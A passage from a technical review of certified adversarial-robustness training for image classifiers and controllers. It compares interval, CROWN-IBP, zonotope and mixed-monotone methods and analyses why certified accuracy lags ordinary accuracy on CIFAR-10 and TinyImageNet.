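Progress depends strongly on the radius. At $8/255$, the best ReLU network in the table has a certified accuracy less than four points above the 32.04% reached in 2018, and an ordinary accuracy about four points above that year's 49.49%. Well-tuned interval training almost matches the newest methods at this radius, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. At the two smaller radii, the newer methods are about nine points ahead of plain interval training.

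Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table mean little, because results vary between training runs. De Palma repeated the training of CC-Dist six times and obtained an average certified accuracy of $35.05 \pm 0.50$% at $8/255$. Several results in the table fall within that range.

The figures are probably too high for new images as well. Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice problematic but followed it to keep their results comparable. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images to choose the settings, the trade-offs on the CIFAR-10 test set were almost always worse. Training on fewer images might explain part of this drop.

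### The 63% and 99% figures

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* compares the accuracy of the best provably robust networks on CIFAR-10, less than 63%, with that of ordinary networks, more than 99%. It doesn't state $\varepsilon$, but the lower figure almost certainly refers to $\varepsilon = 2/255$, where SABR originally reported 62.84%. No deterministic method comes near 63% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

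The comparison also sets certified accuracy, the lower figure, against ordinary accuracy, the higher one. The same SABR network classified 79.24% of unaltered images correctly, so the gap in ordinary accuracy is about 20 points, not 36.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Melis and colleagues report that training on tighter relaxations has consistently given worse results than training on intervals, even though tighter bounds rule out fewer good networks. They cite two explanations from earlier research.

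The first, which they credit to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. The fixed rule for linear bounds can cause such a discontinuity because the slope of its lower line switches from 1 to 0 when $-l$ reaches $u$. If $u = 1$, for example, the switch happens at $l = -1$.

| Lower end $l$ of the ReLU's input | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.01 | −1.02 |
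|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the linear rule | −0.98 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound from intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tiny change in the weights can move $l$ past −1, which makes the linear bound jump by 1. The slope of the loss does not reflect the jump, so an algorithm that follows the slope can step in the wrong direction. Interval bounds never jump, because each rule is a continuous function of the endpoints. A related problem is that a bound can be very sensitive to small changes in the weights even when it doesn't jump.

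The second explanation, which is compatible with the first, is that interval training changes the network so that interval bounds become tight, while training on other relaxations does not. The looseness of the intervals would then be a useful training signal, because it steers the weights away from cancellations like the one between $h_1$ and $h_2$.

The retuned results suggest a weaker effect. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and one backward pass of linear bounds for the output, which usually gives tighter bounds than plain intervals. At $2/255$, it beats plain intervals by about five percentage points on certified accuracy and seven on ordinary accuracy. At $8/255$, it is about one point behind on certified accuracy.

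CROWN-IBP also has a setting for how far training moves from the linear bounds back to plain intervals. Kaulen and colleagues found that keeping a large share of the linear bounds to the end works best at $2/255$, whereas finishing with almost pure intervals is essential at $8/255$. This fits the first explanation, because larger boxes make more ReLUs unstable, and only unstable ReLUs can cause the jumps. But the experiment varied many settings at once and did not measure discontinuity, so it doesn't show that jumps are the cause.

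A more direct test is to smooth the loss and see whether tighter relaxations then train better than looser ones. If smoothing alone has this effect, that would be good evidence for the first explanation. De Palma cites work that smooths the loss with Gaussian noise and, according to its title, makes training with tight relaxations possible.

### Training on zonotopes

Set-based training, which Koller, Ladner and Althoff introduced in 2025, propagates a zonotope around each training input through the network and adds the size of the output set to the loss. The network learns to give both accurate outputs and small output sets. This is useful for controllers, whose outputs are commands instead of classes.

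Unlike interval training, the method accounts for the cancellation in $h_1 - h_2$ and does not penalise it, but it needs far more computation. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, estimate that each training step takes up to $q$ times as long as an ordinary one, where $q$ is the number of unknowns in the zonotope and grows with the number of inputs and neurons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so $q$ would be in the thousands.

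### Mixed-monotone networks

Fingerhut and colleagues avoid propagating sets by changing the network's architecture. Suppose that

$$N(x) = g(x, x)$$

where $g$ never decreases when its first argument grows and never increases when its second argument grows. If $x$ lies in the box $[a, b]$, then

$$g(a, b) \;\le\; g(x, b) \;\le\; g(x, x) \;\le\; g(b, x) \;\le\; g(b, a)$$

so evaluating $g$ twice gives sound bounds for the whole box, however many inputs and layers the network has.

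In their networks, $g(a, b) = P(a) - Q(b)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are nondecreasing subnetworks. To guarantee this, they replace every weight by its absolute value and use nondecreasing activations. The same function can have several such decompositions, which can give different bounds. They compare two decompositions of $1 - |x - 1|$, whose true range on $[0, 2]$ is $[0, 1]$.

| $P(x)$ | $Q(x)$ | Lower bound $P(0) - Q(2)$ | Upper bound $P(2) - Q(0)$ |
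|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | −2 | 2 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | −1 | 1 |

No decomposition of this kind gives tighter bounds than the second. The width of the bounds is the increase of $P$ plus the increase of $Q$, which is at least the total distance that $N$ moves up and down across the box. Here $N$ rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so the width is at least 2. For a function of one input, the bounds can therefore be exact only if the function is monotone on the box, which agrees with the impossibility results for intervals. Most functions are nearly monotone on small boxes, so the loss of precision there can be small.

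During training, the loss is the squared prediction error plus $\beta$ times the width of the bounds around each input. This takes three ordinary runs of the network per example. The weight $\beta$ has to be chosen carefully, as in a simulation of water tanks:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of bounds relative to sampled range | 1.883 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
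| Share of variation predicted ($R^2$) | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9985 | 0.9852 | 0.8646 |

A small penalty removes the looseness in the bounds with almost no loss of accuracy. A larger penalty can narrow the bounds further only by flattening the function, which reduces accuracy. Across all the benchmarks, the architecture's $R^2$ was at most 0.011 below that of an ordinary network.

On eight-layer networks for a function of one input, the new bounds were on average 5% wider than the sampled range, compared with 26% for CROWN and 44% for zonotopes. α-CROWN was the tightest, at 0.2%, but took 4.3 seconds per box instead of 0.2 milliseconds. The new bounds were much looser on shallow networks. In a separate comparison on two-layer networks, they were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, while the zonotope bounds were only 8% wider than it.

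Plain interval analysis gives the same bounds on these networks, because nothing inside $P$ or $Q$ can cancel. The tightness therefore comes from the architecture and the training, although the two-run method is about ten times faster in the tests. Fingerhut and colleagues have tested only networks that predict numbers, mostly with few inputs, so they report no certified accuracy to compare with that of the image classifiers. Their test over several time steps used a system that preserves the order of its states, which suits the method particularly well.

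### What causes the accuracy gap?

Comparing AD-CERT's students with their teachers, which have the same architecture and training images, helps to show where the loss arises. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Accuracy in percent | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, unaltered images | 88.67 | 73.55 | 46.78 |
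| Teacher, under attack | 72.41 | 41.99 | 33.16 |
| Student, unaltered images | 79.21 | 53.69 | 40.06 |
| Student, under attack | 68.39 | 36.69 | 31.14 |
| Student, certified | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 |

At $8/255$, the student's certified accuracy is 37.7 points below the teacher's ordinary accuracy. The teacher, which was not trained to be verifiable, already loses 31.6 of these points under attack. Making the network verifiable lowers accuracy under attack by another 5.3 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of learning a robust classifier. The verifier leaves at most 0.85 points undecided, so a better one could hardly reduce the gap. The student's 20-point loss on unaltered images is different, because the teacher does much better on them with the same architecture.

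Four explanations are common.

**Expressivity.** *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* concludes that provably robust networks have no fundamental limit on their expressive power, because some network with tight interval bounds always exists. This is true if the network can be as large as necessary. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at radius $8/255$, because SortNet does much better there. SortNet's output can never change by more than its input in $\ell_\infty$ distance, so a prediction is provably robust if the top class's score exceeds the others by enough. SortNet's advantage shows that architecture matters at this radius. But the existence theorem also covers ReLU networks, so any limitation must concern networks of practical size or the ones that training finds.

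**Network size.** In a preliminary experiment at $2/255$, Kaulen and colleagues compared networks with five, seven and nine layers and different widths. A wide seven-layer network gave very good trade-offs, but some of the best settings used the standard width or only five layers, so making networks moderately larger is not a reliable remedy. We can't infer from this experiment how networks thousands of times larger would perform, and the 300-second verification limit may have favoured small networks.

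**Optimisation** has the most support as the main obstacle at small radii. With the same basic architecture and data, better losses and tuning raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56% to 65%. On TinyImageNet, retuning alone raised SABR's certified accuracy from 20.96% to 28.86%. Results also vary with details such as the teacher. CC-Dist certified 64.6% at $2/255$ in De Palma's experiments but 59.8% when Melis and colleagues ran it with their own teacher and AD-CERT's settings. But at $8/255$ the same improvements have hardly helped, so either optimisation is not the main obstacle there or nobody has found the right method yet.

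**Data.** On MNIST, AD-CERT has an ordinary accuracy of 98.85% and certifies 93.98% of images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, nearly ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius. Interval-based training can therefore work very well when the classes are easy to separate. More training data might also help on harder images. Adding artificially generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy at $8/255$ from 40.39% to 41.78%, a small gain but larger than the difference between plain intervals and AD-CERT at the same radius.
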